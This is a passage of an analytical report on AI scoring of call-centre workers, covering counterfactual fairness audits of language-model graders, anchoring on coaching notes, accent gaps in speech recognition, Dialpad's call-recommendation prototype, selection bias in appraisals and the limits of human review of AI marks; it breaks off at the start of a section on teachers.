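The union representatives who suspected that scoring software put some workers at a disadvantage had no way to check, because a worker who gets 84 for a call can't find out what she would have got under another name. Anyone who can run the software can test this by scoring the same transcript twice with only the name changed. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues ran this kind of test on 18 language models in February 2026, using 3,000 real transcripts from 12 industries. Their bad results are more believable because their employer, Observe.AI, sells call-scoring software and had little to gain from publishing them.

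### How the audit worked

Each model answered yes/no questions from real call-centre scorecards. The 30 questions were six questions in five wordings each. Two are fairly factual: whether the worker resolved the issue, and whether she revealed a customer's personal details before the customer gave them. The other four call for more judgement: whether the customer had a positive experience, whether the worker avoided helping, whether she listened actively, and whether she matched the customer's tone. Three trained people answered the questions for the original transcripts, and the majority's answer counted as correct. The team balanced the set so that "yes" and "no" were equally common.

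They then made altered copies of the transcripts, changing one feature at a time that should not affect the answer. Some edits swapped words, so that "Monica" became "Dmitri Volkov" or "sir" became "ma'am". Others added a remark, such as a worker mentioning her screen reader. Others put a few lines of background above the transcript, giving the worker's past scores, job title or earlier coaching notes. They tested 13 features in all, covering the worker's identity, the context and the style of speech.

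An edit can accidentally change what happened on a call. The team had Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet compare each reworded transcript with the original, and threw out those whose meaning had changed. The model rejected 16% of the edits that added ethnic cues and 20% of those that added religious ones. People then checked the surviving edits and agreed that about 98% or more kept their meaning. Claude 4 Sonnet was also one of the 18 models in the audit, and its answers were the most consistent, possibly in part because it had already judged the surviving pairs to be equivalent.

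Language models can also give different answers to the same question about the same text, so the team ran unchanged transcripts more than once to see how many answers changed by chance.

### Two measures of inconsistency

The *counterfactual flip rate* is the share of comparisons in which a model's yes/no answer differs between two versions of a call. With N calls, P pairs of versions per call and D pairs whose answers differ, it is:

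flip rate = D / (N × P)

Suppose a model grades three copies of one of Ana's calls. The coaching note above the transcript is flattering in the first copy, mixed in the second and critical in the third. The model answers yes, yes and no when asked whether Ana listened actively. The three copies form three pairs, and the answers differ in two of them, so the flip rate for this call is 2/3.

The *mean absolute score difference* does the same for scores from 0 to 100, which the models gave for their confidence in an answer, for the worker's strengths and for how little she needed to improve. If s and s′ are the scores for two versions of a call, it is:

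mean absolute score difference = (sum of |s − s′| over all pairs) / (N × P)

If Ana gets 70 with one note and 55 with another, that pair contributes 15.

### The results

The average flip rate ran from 5.4% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 13.0% for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. Averaged over all 18 models, the rates for individual features were:

| What differed between the two versions | Answers that flipped |
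| --- | --- |
| Nothing (repeat run) | 3.80% |
| Worker's ethnicity, by name only | 6.02% |
| Worker's religion, by name only | 6.25% |
| Worker's gender | 6.78% |
| Politeness | 6.93% |
| Formality | 7.07% |
| Directness | 7.63% |
| Strength of empathy | 7.85% |
| Worker's past scores | 9.00% |
| Worker's religion, with religious phrases | 9.24% |
| Description of the customer | 9.64% |
| Worker's ethnicity, with linguistic cues | 9.71% |
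| Notes from earlier coaching | 16.44% |

The coaching notes stand out even more in the 0–100 scores. Changing them moved the improvement score by 26 points on average, while changing the worker's gender moved it by 3.5.

Suppose Calder Broadband asks 20 questions worth 5 marks each and gives the model Ana's earlier coaching notes along with her call. If her manager replaced one set of notes with another, about 3.3 of the 20 answers would flip. If he ran the model again without changing anything, about 0.8 would. If all 3.3 went against her, she would lose about 16 marks, though some might go in her favour. These figures are averages over many models and mostly subjective questions, so a good model checking whether she gave her name would probably flip less often.

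Whenever an answer flips, one of the two answers must be wrong, because the correct answer is the same for both versions. A flip rate of 16.44% therefore means the models were wrong at least 8.2% of the time, averaged over the two versions. But a low flip rate doesn't mean a model is accurate. A model that answered "no" to every question would have a flip rate of zero, and on this balanced set it would be wrong half the time.

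### Who loses marks?

A flip rate doesn't show which group scores lower. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about calls under a man's name, then the same 1,000 under a woman's, and 68 answers flip. If 34 flip in each direction, men and women have the same average. If all 68 are worse under the woman's name, women score 6.8 percentage points lower. The score difference has the same limitation, because it doesn't show whether a score went up or down. The appendix cited for more detailed results gives the same two measures for 1,200 synthetic calls, again without showing which group did worse. The audit therefore gives no evidence that the models favour men over women or one ethnic group over another.

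Much of the inconsistency may have nothing to do with identity. Language models can react to small changes of any kind, and rerunning a model on identical text doesn't measure this. Replacing one man's name with another's would be a better test. The synthetic calls include a similar one. Adding irrelevant facts, such as the time of day and the weather, flipped 6.9% of answers across eight models, compared with 6.4% for changing the worker's gender and 5.7% for changing the ethnicity of her name. Marking a worker down because of an irrelevant fact is still unfair, even though it isn't sex discrimination.

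The higher rate for ethnicity with linguistic cues is also hard to interpret. In the examples, a South Asian worker remarks that she has had her morning chai, and a white worker greets the customer with "howdy folks". A model might react to the ethnicity or to the chatter during a service call. The team could have separated these effects by adding an equally irrelevant remark with no ethnic association.

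Politeness, formality, directness and empathy all had slightly higher flip rates than gender, although Mayilvaghanan and colleagues describe the models as unexpectedly robust to changes in style. If a 6.78% flip rate for gender is a concern, so is 7% or 8% for style, particularly since directness and formality vary between cultures. But some of these flips may be correct. One edit turned a polite request for a phone number into "Provide me the phone number linked to your account", and two of the six questions are about tone. If an employer wants to reward courtesy, those two versions should get different marks. Style is irrelevant only to questions such as whether the worker fixed the problem, and the published tables don't separate the results by question.

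Human review of individual calls would miss most of this. A manager who reads Ana's transcript may notice that a mark is wrong, but can't see that the model would have passed her under another name. An employer can find that out by running a paired test on its own calls. Asking the model 20 questions about two versions of each of 500 calls would produce 20,000 answers and cost about $35, even at the highest price in Laskar and colleagues' 2026 test. The employer should then subtract one group's pass rate from the other's to see which group the model favours, because the flip rate doesn't show this.

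### Old notes and old scores

The large effect of coaching notes is an example of *anchoring*, in which a number or note seen first biases a later judgement. People are prone to it too. For Ana, anchoring could make one mistake last for months. Because of her garbled greeting, the model advised her to name the company. If the next month's prompt includes that advice, it suggests to the model that she doesn't name it, and any marks she loses as a result lead to further critical notes.

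In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade 20 texts from 0 to 5, with and without a note saying that the text was a revision and giving an earlier score. The earlier score was a random number below 4, so it was unrelated to the text's quality. Seven of the eight models gave lower grades when they saw the note. The drop was 0.7 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet but only 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. The study tested only low earlier scores, so it doesn't show whether high ones raise grades as much as low ones lower them.

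They also tested 441 real messages from a system that checks whether marketing campaigns follow the rules. An older model had mislabelled 222 of them. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 corrected 22% of these mistakes when given only the message, but 11% when also given the wrong label. The team then gave GPT-4.1 wrong labels for the other messages. Of the 167 it had classified correctly without a suggested label, it switched 17 to the wrong one. Laskar and colleagues' results suggest sending uncertain answers to a stronger model to check, but that model may correct fewer mistakes if it is given the first model's answer.

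Telling a model to ignore such information doesn't reliably work. In the marketing test, a warning to disregard the earlier label eliminated the loss of accuracy. In a test of numerical grades, a warning didn't reduce the drop, and asking the model to reason step by step made the drop bigger. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues gave eight models detailed instructions to ignore identity, past performance and style. Flip rates fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about half an answer on a 20-question scorecard, though one model's rate rose slightly. In the same instructions, the team also told the models to answer "no" where the transcript lacked explicit evidence, which could make answers more consistent without making them fairer. The team gives no accuracy figures for this test.

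A simpler solution is to leave out the old notes and scores, since nobody needs them to judge whether Ana solved today's problem. An employer that wants coaching to build on earlier advice can have the model grade the call first, then show the model the history only when it writes the new note. The audit doesn't show how many commercial products include such a history.

### Accuracy

On the unaltered transcripts, the models agreed with the human answers 82% of the time on average, ranging from 66% for Llama 3.2 3B to 94% for Amazon's Nova Premier. Guessing would score about 50%.

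These mistakes can lower good workers' scores even if a model is equally likely to err in either direction. Suppose it gets 18% of answers wrong, whether the worker deserves a pass or a fail. Someone who deserves to pass 90% of questions then passes 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.18, or 76%. A colleague who deserves 70% gets 63%. Both lose marks, but the better worker loses more, and the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 13. Scoring more calls doesn't correct this. Such errors may be one reason some British workers' scores dropped after the software arrived.

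Accuracy and consistency were only loosely related. Claude 4 Sonnet and Nova Premier were the two most accurate models, and both had fairly low flip rates. But of two cheaper OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini was right 79% of the time and had a flip rate of 10.9%, while GPT-5 mini was right 81% of the time and had a flip rate of 6.3%. An employer that compares models only on accuracy could easily pick a less consistent one.

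The newest models in the audit date from 2025, and AI companies have released stronger ones since. Within Amazon's Nova family, the flip rate fell from 10.2% for the smallest model to 6.9% for the largest, so today's best models may well do better. But an employer that scores every call has a reason to choose a small, cheap model. The anchoring test was published later than the audit but used models of about the same age. Its results are another reason to test a model before using it, but they don't show how the latest models behave.

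Accuracy also depends on the question. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with human graders on 242 retail and telecoms conversations. The workers were AI voice systems, but the measures resemble those on a human worker's scorecard. The models and the people gave fairly similar average marks for how efficiently a conversation reached its goal. For the customer's experience, the human average was about half the models' average. A model may therefore score too high on some questions and too low on others. Models and people can also disagree about individual conversations when their averages are similar, so even the efficiency marks need checking call by call.

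### Errors in the transcript

The audit edits finished transcripts, so it can't measure what happens when speech-to-text software transcribes some workers more accurately than others. Observe.AI's transcripts had a word error rate (wrong, missing and added words divided by words spoken) of 11.2%, or about 224 errors in a 2,000-word call. These errors may not be spread evenly across speakers.

Koenecke and colleagues found racial disparities in American speech recognition in 2020, and later systems have not reliably closed such gaps. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, they compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the highest error rate. Averaged over the systems, the gap ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 for Vietnamese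 English. It narrowed significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. In one of those, the Irish English set, the newest system's gap was back at the 9-point average.

These figures are for the worst-served accent in each set, and most of the speakers were reading aloud, so we can't use them as the error rate for a particular worker on the phone. Unscripted speech may be harder. For some of the latest systems, Metzger and colleagues found gaps of about 10 points on simple scripted sentences and 20 on unscripted speech.

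One speech recognition system can also be much less accurate than another for a particular accent. On one set of sentences, Meta's MMS had an error rate 65 points higher than an earlier version of OpenAI's Whisper for people whose English was influenced by Nkore, a Ugandan language. Meta designed MMS to cover more languages, so a call-scoring company might not choose it for English. But a company that changes its speech software should check the new software's accuracy for each accent, because the change could lower a worker's marks even if the worker does nothing differently.

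How many marks a worker loses to transcription errors depends on the scorecard. Suppose a question depends on one six-word phrase, and the software gets each word wrong independently. With a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one error in the phrase is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. With a 15% error rate, it is 62%. The language model can often guess what the worker meant, so many of these errors won't affect the score. Names, numbers and compulsory wording are harder to guess. A question about the whole call, such as whether the worker resolved the problem, should be less affected by errors because there is more evidence.

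Some newer models process audio directly, without a transcript, but the gap remains. In *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026), two such models answered spoken comprehension questions correctly about 94% of the time for General American voices. For Mandarin-accented voices, accuracy was 5.7 points lower for OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 and 4.8 points lower for the other model. Both were also 5 to 6 points better at recognising expressiveness in female voices than in male ones. This is a reason for caution with sentiment scores, which may depend on how well the software reads a particular kind of voice.

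A stammer could cause transcription errors too, but neither the audit nor the accent tests measured this. To indicate disability, the audit added a remark to the text, such as a mention of assistive technology. This tested how models respond to the remark, not how well software transcribes disabled workers' speech.

Developers can reduce accent gaps with further training. *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* (2025) reports results for 26 groups of second-language English speakers. For versions of Meta's Seamless model, the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups started at 42 to 53 points. Training aimed at fairness reduced it to 28.5 points in one version, which is still very large.

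An employer can look for the problem among its own staff by having workers read the same short script through their usual headsets and counting the transcription errors. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) also uses recordings of people reading the same sentences, so differences in vocabulary can't explain its results, though differences in equipment could. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) excludes noisy recordings for this reason and warns against comparing groups with too few speakers. If one worker's transcripts are bad, she should try a colleague's headset before anyone blames her accent. She shouldn't lose marks for transcription errors, whether the headset or her accent is the cause.

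Human review can catch these errors if the reviewer listens to the recording. A manager who reads only the transcript sees the same garbled greeting that the model scored, and may well conclude that Ana forgot to name the company.

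## AI Coach Assist: recommending calls without showing a score

Managers have time to review very few calls. AI Coach Assist, a 2023 prototype by Laskar and colleagues, chooses calls for them to review, and people do all the grading. A manager picks a type of question, such as greetings, and the system lists calls on which the worker probably did badly, without showing any scores.

### How the model learned to pick calls

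The model learned from managers' grading. Over a year, the team collected transcripts from call centres in a range of industries, along with the marks that managers had given on 58 scorecard questions. They labelled a call *coachable* on a question if the manager had given it less than half the marks. If Ana's manager gave her 4 out of 10 for her greeting, the call would be coachable on greetings, but with a 5 it wouldn't be.

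Each example combined one question and one transcript into a single text. The team trained a language model on 12,065 of these pairs to estimate how likely each was to be coachable. They adjusted its settings on another 1,653 pairs and tested it on 3,435 more. The model flagged a call if it rated "coachable" more likely than "not coachable".

The Dialpad team tried two small models. DistilBERT is fast but can process at most 512 tokens (words or parts of words), fewer than the average transcript in the data contains. DialogLED's developers had already trained it on long conversations, and the team set its limit at 1,024 tokens.

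| Measure | DialogLED | DistilBERT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision: share of flagged calls that were coachable | 67.92% | 62.53% |
| Recall: share of coachable calls that the model flagged | 63.72% | 58.39% |
| Accuracy: share of all calls that it labelled correctly | 70.52% | 66.25% |

A model that never flagged anything would have been right 54% of the time, because 54% of the test pairs weren't coachable. DialogLED beat that by about 16 points. These results are now dated, since the best models in the 2026 test by Laskar and colleagues reached about 88% on yes/no scorecard questions without any training on the task.

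DialogLED was right 84.62% of the time on greetings and 83.33% on account verification, but only 64% on whether the worker resolved the problem and 63.59% on behavioural questions, such as whether the worker showed proper empathy. The two low figures may be no better than always giving the more common answer. The team had limited the more common label on each question to twice the number of the rarer one, and at that limit, this strategy would be right 67% of the time. They don't report the mix for each type of question, so this comparison is rough.

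Some errors probably happened because the model couldn't read the whole call. At 150 words a minute, Ana's seven-minute call would be about 1,050 words long, so a model that stopped after 1,024 tokens would miss her goodbye. DistilBERT, which could read only half as much, was right 57% of the time on questions about how the call ended. DialogLED's accuracy fell to 67.5% when its input was shortened to 512 tokens, and to 63.6% at 256 tokens.

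When the team gave DialogLED only the transcript, without the question, its accuracy fell to 62.8%, still well above 54%. The model could therefore often predict from the transcript alone that a manager would mark a call down, whatever the question was. A flag for a poor greeting may partly reflect how the rest of the call went.

### When most calls are fine

Laskar and colleagues balanced the data to give the model plenty of coachable and non-coachable pairs, so 46% of the pairs in the test set were coachable. The *base rate*, meaning the share of all calls that are truly coachable, could be much lower on an ordinary day in a call centre where most workers greet most customers properly, and precision depends heavily on that rate.

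To see how heavily, we need to know how often the model flags a sound call. The test set had 1,580 coachable pairs and 1,855 sound ones. With a recall of 63.72%, DialogLED flagged about 1,007 of the coachable pairs. They made up 67.92% of everything it flagged, so it flagged about 1,482 pairs in all. The other 475 were *false flags*, meaning calls that a careful reviewer would pass, and 475 out of 1,855 is about 26%. (This is approximate, since the same numbers imply an accuracy of 69.5%, a point below the reported one.)

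Now apply those rates to 1,000 calls at Calder Broadband, and assume that 10% of them have a coachable greeting:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coachable | 64 | 36 | 100 |
| Sound | 230 | 670 | 900 |
| Total | 294 | 706 | 1,000 |

Only 64 of the 294 flagged calls (about 22%) are coachable. That is twice the rate a manager would find by picking calls at random, but nearly four in five flags are false. Sound calls outnumber coachable ones nine to one, so even a modest error rate on sound calls produces many false flags. The model is no less accurate than it was in the test.

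In general, if p is the base rate, r is the recall and f is the share of sound calls that the model flags:

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

A better model helps, though less than one might hope. The 18 models tested by Mayilvaghanan and colleagues agreed with human graders 82% of the time on average, and 88% is about the best result in the 2026 Dialpad test. If we assume that a model with either accuracy does equally well on coachable and sound calls, the share of flagged calls that are truly coachable would be:

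| Base rate | 2023 prototype | Model that is right 82% of the time | Model that is right 88% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 12% | 19% | 28% |
| 10% | 22% | 34% | 45% |
| 20% | 38% | 53% | 65% |
| 30% | 52% | 66% | 76% |
| 46% | 68% | 80% | 86% |

At a base rate of 10%, two thirds of the 82% model's flags are still false, as are more than half of the 88% model's.

The 10% is an assumption, and the true figure will vary between workplaces and questions. *Your Call May Be Recorded for Automatic Quality-Control* (Park, 2008) used calls to an automotive company, and human reviewers had rated 70% of the training calls as good. The other 30% fell short overall, but few of them will have failed on every question, so the base rate for any one question could be quite different.

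False flags matter much less in this design than they would in an automatic one. If Calder Broadband let the prototype fail greetings by itself, 294 of the 1,000 calls would fail, though only 100 deserved to. With call recommendation, a manager plays the first ten seconds of each flagged call and passes the 230 with sound greetings, if he doesn't simply accept the AI's flags. The main drawback is the time this takes him, but a random search would take longer, because he would have to check about 640 calls to find 64 coachable ones.

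### Shorter lists and IBM's earlier systems

The calculation assumes that managers see every call the model flags. Laskar and colleagues describe a list of calls "highly likely" to be coachable, and a list of only the most likely calls would have fewer false flags. They don't report how precision changes with the length of the list, but IBM reported this for a similar system 17 years earlier.

*Automated Quality Monitoring in the Call Center with ASR and Maximum Entropy* (Zweig, Siohan and colleagues, 2006) describes software that ranked calls to IBM's North American help desk from worst to best. The software answered 21 of the 31 scorecard questions by searching the transcript for phrases such as "thank you for calling", then combined the result with an estimate based on features such as long silences and hesitations. In a test on 195 calls, a call counted as bad if human graders had put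 it in the bottom fifth, so about 20% of randomly chosen calls would be bad. Of the calls the software ranked in the bottom fifth, 44% were bad. Of the few it ranked worst, more than 60% were bad.

Park got a similar result at IBM two years later, finding 2.7 times as many bad calls by sampling the bottom fifth as by random selection. But the test had only 77 calls, so the bottom fifth was about 15. Park's overall accuracy of 72.7% was also only slightly better than the roughly 70% he would have got by calling every call good, if the test calls had the same mix as the training calls.

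A shorter list misses more coachable calls. If a manager reviews only the 20 most suspicious of Calder Broadband's 1,000 calls, he can find at most 20 of the 100 coachable ones. That is fine for coaching, since he doesn't need 64 examples of the same bad greeting to correct it, but it is a poor way to find every call on which a worker gave out a customer's personal details.

IBM's 2006 system recommended calls and also showed managers the scores. Its display listed each call with its score and the worker's name, along with an evaluation form that the software had filled in and the reviewer could change. Dialpad's contribution was therefore more the decision to leave out the score than the idea of recommending calls.

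### Flagged calls can't measure a worker

Even without an AI score, managers can create a misleading score of their own. Ana's manager reviews flagged calls, grades each one carefully and enters the results. If 10% of Ana's calls are coachable, about 22% of the ones he grades will be. Even though every grade is correct, her record shows more than twice her actual rate of coachable calls. Grading more flagged calls doesn't help, because the recorded rate just gets closer to 22%.

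The calls he grades differ systematically from the calls she takes, which is called *selection bias*. If Calder Broadband switched from grading random calls to grading flagged ones in January and kept the same targets, every worker's results would fall sharply that month, even if nobody's work got worse.

Flagging inflates everybody's results, and flagged calls allow a fair comparison between workers only if the software makes errors at the same rate for everybody. Suppose Ana and a colleague each have 10% coachable calls. The software wrongly flags 26% of his sound calls but 40% of hers, because it often garbles the company's name when she says it. Out of 1,000 calls each, he gets 294 flags and she gets 424. A manager who counts flags will wrongly think that Ana is worse. A manager who grades the flagged calls will find that 22% of his are coachable but only 15% of hers, and will wrongly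 think that she is better.

The number of flags is an especially bad measure. A third worker with twice as many coachable calls as Ana's colleague, 20% rather than 10%, would get 332 flags, only 38 more than he does, while transcription errors on Ana's calls add 130.

The remedy is to appraise workers on a random sample of their calls and use the flagged calls only for coaching. A manager who reviewed five random calls a month would have 60 by the end of the year. If 10% of a worker's calls were coachable, the share in that sample would typically be off by about 4 percentage points by chance, so the estimate would not be very precise, but it would not be biased against her.

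Reviewing both kinds of call also sacrifices few coachable calls. If a manager has time for ten calls per worker each month and picks them all at random, he will find one coachable call on average. If he picks five at random and five from the flagged list, he will find about 1.6, compared with 2.2 if he used only the list. Call-centre software can already pick the random calls. Talkdesk's *Random Sampling of Calls to Evaluate in QM* explains how to set up a rule that draws calls for evaluation.

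A manager can use flagged calls in an appraisal, but only if they review unflagged ones too. In the Calder Broadband example, 29.4% of calls are flagged and 22% of those are coachable, while 70.6% are unflagged and 5% of those are coachable. Weighting each rate by its share of calls gives 0.294 × 22% + 0.706 × 5%, or 10%, which is the correct rate for all calls. This method would work well for a whole call centre. For one worker, the manager would need to grade a good number of calls from each group, and a random sample is simpler to explain to the worker.

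In 2004, managers at the US tax agency, the IRS, didn't keep to the sampling plan for grading staff who helped taxpayers face to face. *Improved Internal Controls and Contact Recording Are Needed to Ensure the Accuracy* (2005), an audit by the agency's inspector general, TIGTA, found that managers had skipped 168 of the 1,550 workers they should have observed and had added reviews outside the plan for another 455. The auditors concluded that the results didn't represent the workforce, and the IRS stopped using them as a quality measure for two years.

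IRS's *Accounts Management Guide for Managers* (2026), which covers the agency's telephone staff, now sets out what each set of reviews is for. Managers may not use reviews from the national quality sample to evaluate an employee, though they may use them to give feedback. Coaching reviews are separate and don't count towards an appraisal either. For appraisals, a central team normally reviews at least four pieces of work a month for each eligible worker, with a mix of calls and letters for those who handle both. A worker can listen to a call used in her evaluation during paid time. If she disputes an error and her manager agrees with her, the manager must ask the central team to reconsider it. The agency already used random selection for appraisals under an older manual, IRS's *Employee Work Reviews*, which describes managers using recorded calls for "required random reviews".

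A call centre that adopted this remedy would have to assign each call to one purpose before the manager heard it. Otherwise he could hear a terrible flagged call and then decide to use it in the appraisal. The call centre would also need an exception for serious misconduct, since no employer could ignore a flagged call on which a worker stole a customer's card number.

### The four safeguards

Laskar and colleagues foresaw some of this. They warn that managers might misuse the list by treating every recommended call as bad without reviewing it, or by assuming that a worker with more recommended calls is a worse worker. They also worry about scorecard questions biased by race or gender. They propose four safeguards.

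The simplest safeguard is to instruct supervisors that a recommendation isn't a judgement and that they must review the call before deciding anything. Employers should do this, since it costs almost nothing, but a busy manager can ignore an instruction and the worker may never find out. A written agreement protects her better because she can cite a breach of it in a grievance, which she can't easily do with an instruction. The State of Oregon, for example, tentatively agreed with a union that it would not review monitored calls solely to start disciplinary proceedings, and that coaching based on them would be non-disciplinary.

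The second safeguard is to mix in calls that the model rates very highly, without telling managers which are which. Even with the score hidden, managers who received only suspected failures would know that the AI had flagged every call, and they might hear a normal greeting as curt. With a mixed list, they have to judge each call themselves. They will also find good calls to use in training other workers.

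However, mixing removes much of the list's benefit. At the 10% base rate, a list of 20 calls, half of them flagged, would contain at most about 2.7 coachable calls: about 2.2 in the flagged half and at most about 0.5 in the other. Twenty random calls would contain about two. The mixed list is only slightly better than random choice at finding calls to coach, and unlike a random sample it can't be used for appraisals, because it leaves out the calls in the middle. With the 88% model and the same assumptions, the mixed list would contain about 4.6 coachable calls, so it becomes more useful as models improve. An employer could also mix in fewer good calls, though managers would then have more reason to assume that any given call was bad.

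Third, the system could limit how many calls it recommends for any one worker. For a worker who takes 600 calls a month, the prototype would produce about 176 flags on a single question. With a limit of five, practically every worker would have exactly five recommended calls, so nobody could tell from the number who is worse. But if the list is short and contains only the most suspicious calls in the whole team, some workers may reach the limit while others have no calls on it. Recommending a fixed number of calls for each worker would avoid this.

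A limit also makes it harder to build a case against someone. The worker in the earlier example, whose employer wanted to dismiss her, had 33 bad calls out of 6,600 in a year. If its error rates applied, the prototype would flag 21 of the 33, along with about 1,680 sound calls. Her employer could work through them all, starting with the most suspicious. With a limit of five a month, it would see only 60 calls. IBM's 2006 display had no such limit and let a reviewer pull up the worst fifth of a named worker's calls. The drawback is that the limit also applies to a struggling worker who would welcome more help, but her manager can always offer to listen to more calls with her.

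The last safeguard is to limit the system to questions used in its training, from which the developers would exclude any that could be biased. This would stop an employer from asking whether a worker "sounds local", but it would not help when managers have answered a reasonable question unfairly. For example, the training data includes "Did the agent show proper empathy statements?", and a manager's idea of proper empathy may depend on how he was brought up to speak.

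None of the four safeguards deals with selection bias. A manager can follow the instructions, grade a mixed list of permitted questions, stay within the limit and still put the results in an appraisal.

### Does the design avoid ethical concerns?

Laskar and colleagues write that because managers must still review the calls, the prototype "may not cause any ethical concerns". They word this cautiously and follow it with the list of possible misuses, but the claim is still too optimistic, even for an employer that uses the system as they intend.

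The first problem is that the model learns from managers' past scores, including their mistakes and prejudices. If one manager regularly marked down blunt workers, a model trained on those marks may flag blunt workers throughout the company, including those whose own managers never minded. The test wouldn't reveal this, since it counts the model as correct whenever the model agrees with the manager. The team doesn't report how often the model wrongly flagged calls by workers of different backgrounds.

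The AI Coach Assist paper also does not report how often two managers would have given the same call the same mark. The IRS audit gives some idea of how unreliable such marks can be. TIGTA estimated that 21% of the managers' checklists contained errors that affected the accuracy score, which measures whether the taxpayer got the right answer. The checklists covered face-to-face meetings in the first months of a new system, so managers with recordings and more practice should make fewer errors.

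Retraining could make matters worse. If managers grade only the calls that the model recommends, the new training data will include its false flags but none of the coachable calls it missed. Adding grades from a random sample of calls would fix this, which is another reason to keep one.

Extra scrutiny is a burden even when each review is fair. If 22% of both workers' calls are coachable, a manager who reviews 20 of Ana's calls and ten of her colleague's can expect to criticise about four of hers and two of his. If the manager also wrongly fails the occasional sound call, that will happen to Ana about twice as often.

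Finally, the monitoring continues, since the software has to analyse every call. Dialpad removed card numbers, phone numbers and similar details from its training data, and it doesn't use transcripts if "the user" refuses permission. The paper doesn't specify whether the user is the employer, the worker or the customer. If it is the employer, a worker has no say in whether Dialpad uses her calls to train the system that selects them.

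An employer that grades all 600 of a worker's monthly calls can send her 600 coaching notes, whereas a manager who reviews only the ten calls that AI Coach Assist recommends will send her ten. Fewer notes might mean less stress, since Siegel and colleagues found that monitoring was more strongly linked to stress where the monitoring system gave people feedback. But a worker who knows that the software picked those ten calls because they looked bad may dread the reviews more than she would dread reviews of ten random calls.

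### What Dialpad sells now

Dialpad now sells the kind of scoring its researchers avoided in 2023. Dialpad's *Optimize quality assurance with AI Scorecards* advertises AI grading of every customer conversation and a leaderboard that shows scorecard grades beside other performance figures. It is unclear whether AI Coach Assist ever went on sale.

According to Dialpad's customer guide, *AI Scorecards*, employers can have the AI grade calls automatically, suggest answers for a supervisor to review and submit, or take no part in grading. When it grades automatically, the AI records "No" if it can't find an answer or if the question is unclear. On most scorecards "No" loses marks, so a worker can be marked down because the AI was uncertain. When it makes suggestions, it fills in only the "Yes" answers and leaves the others to the supervisor. A mistaken suggestion will therefore usually give a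 worker marks she didn't earn, and the supervisor decides whether she loses any.

Employers can also set a single answer to fail the whole scorecard, which gives the worker 0% for the call. A worker who deserved full marks on every call would average 95% if the AI wrongly gave that answer on 5% of them.

The guide includes some sensible precautions. Employers can allow "not applicable" as an answer and explain when it applies. The AI gives a reason for each yes/no answer, so a worker who can see it has something to dispute. If the AI service breaks down, the software leaves the call ungraded rather than recording a zero. But the software no longer uses a fixed set of questions. Employers can write their own, and they can publish a question even if the software warns that it is unintelligible or full of jargon.

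This change shows that a design choice offers little protection when the vendor can reverse it in the next product. It isn't evidence that call recommendation failed, because grading every call is now cheap and many employers want grades, which could also explain the change.

### No trial with workers

The Dialpad paper and the two IBM papers report no trials with workers. All three compare the software's choices with grades that managers had already given. The Dialpad team expects the system to improve coaching, workers' performance and customer satisfaction, but measured none of these. It also didn't ask workers whether they would prefer managers to review flagged calls or random ones.

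A call centre could fairly easily run a trial by randomly assigning teams to three groups, in which managers see random calls, recommended calls without scores, or AI scores for every call. After six months, graders who didn't know which group a worker was in could mark a random sample of calls from each. They would need about 3,200 calls per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in coachable calls from 10% to 8%, and more if each worker's calls tend to be similar. The employer should also compare stress, resignations and disciplinary cases, because a system that improves calls could still make the job worse.

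## Experiments on whether human reviewers correct AI errors

AI Coach Assist leaves all the grading to managers, and most other safeguards for call-centre workers also depend on a manager overruling the software when it is wrong. Many governments also rely on human review. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 40 policies that require people to oversee the algorithms governments use. Green concluded that people can't do the job these policies give them, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look safer than they are. Human review is nevertheless quickly becoming the default safeguard in American plans for AI in government, according to *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026).

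Later experiments mostly support Green's doubts about reviewers. But they also show reviewers rejecting good advice, which needs a different remedy.

### How many wrong marks survive

Suppose Calder Broadband's software gives workers 100 wrong marks in a month. Managers review 20% of all marks, chosen at random, so they see about 20 of the wrong ones. If they catch half of those, they correct 10 and leave 90. In general, if W is the number of wrong marks, r is the share of marks that managers review and c is the share of errors they catch when they look:

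surviving errors = W(1 − rc)

Starting from 100 wrong marks, this leaves:

| Share of marks reviewed | Reviewers catch 30% | Reviewers catch 50% | Reviewers catch 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 97 | 95 | 91 |
| 20% | 94 | 90 | 82 |
| 50% | 85 | 75 | 55 |
| 100% | 70 | 50 | 10 |

If reviewers looked at only 20% of 100 wrong marks, they would leave at least 80 uncorrected, even if they caught every error they saw. An employer that reviews so few marks will gain more from choosing them well, for example by having managers review the answers that the AI is least sure of, than from training managers to be more careful. If the reviewed marks contained 60 of the 100 errors instead of 20, catching half of them would leave 70 errors rather than 90. If managers review every mark that is about to affect pay or discipline, as the Co-op could promise, r is 100% for those marks and the number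 of errors left among them depends only on c.

The formula does not account for reviewers changing correct marks to wrong ones. Suppose the 100 wrong marks are among 1,000, and managers review 200 at random, of which 20 are wrong and 180 right. If they correct 10 of the wrong marks but also wrongly change 5% of the right ones, they create nine new errors, and the total falls only from 100 to 99. If they wrongly change 10% of the right ones, the total rises to 108.

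Reviewers are less likely to reduce the total number of errors as the software improves. If only 20 of the 1,000 marks were wrong, the same managers would see four of those errors, correct two and introduce about ten new ones. Reviewers of a very accurate system add more errors than they correct unless they hardly ever change a correct mark.

### Teachers who saw a wrong mark

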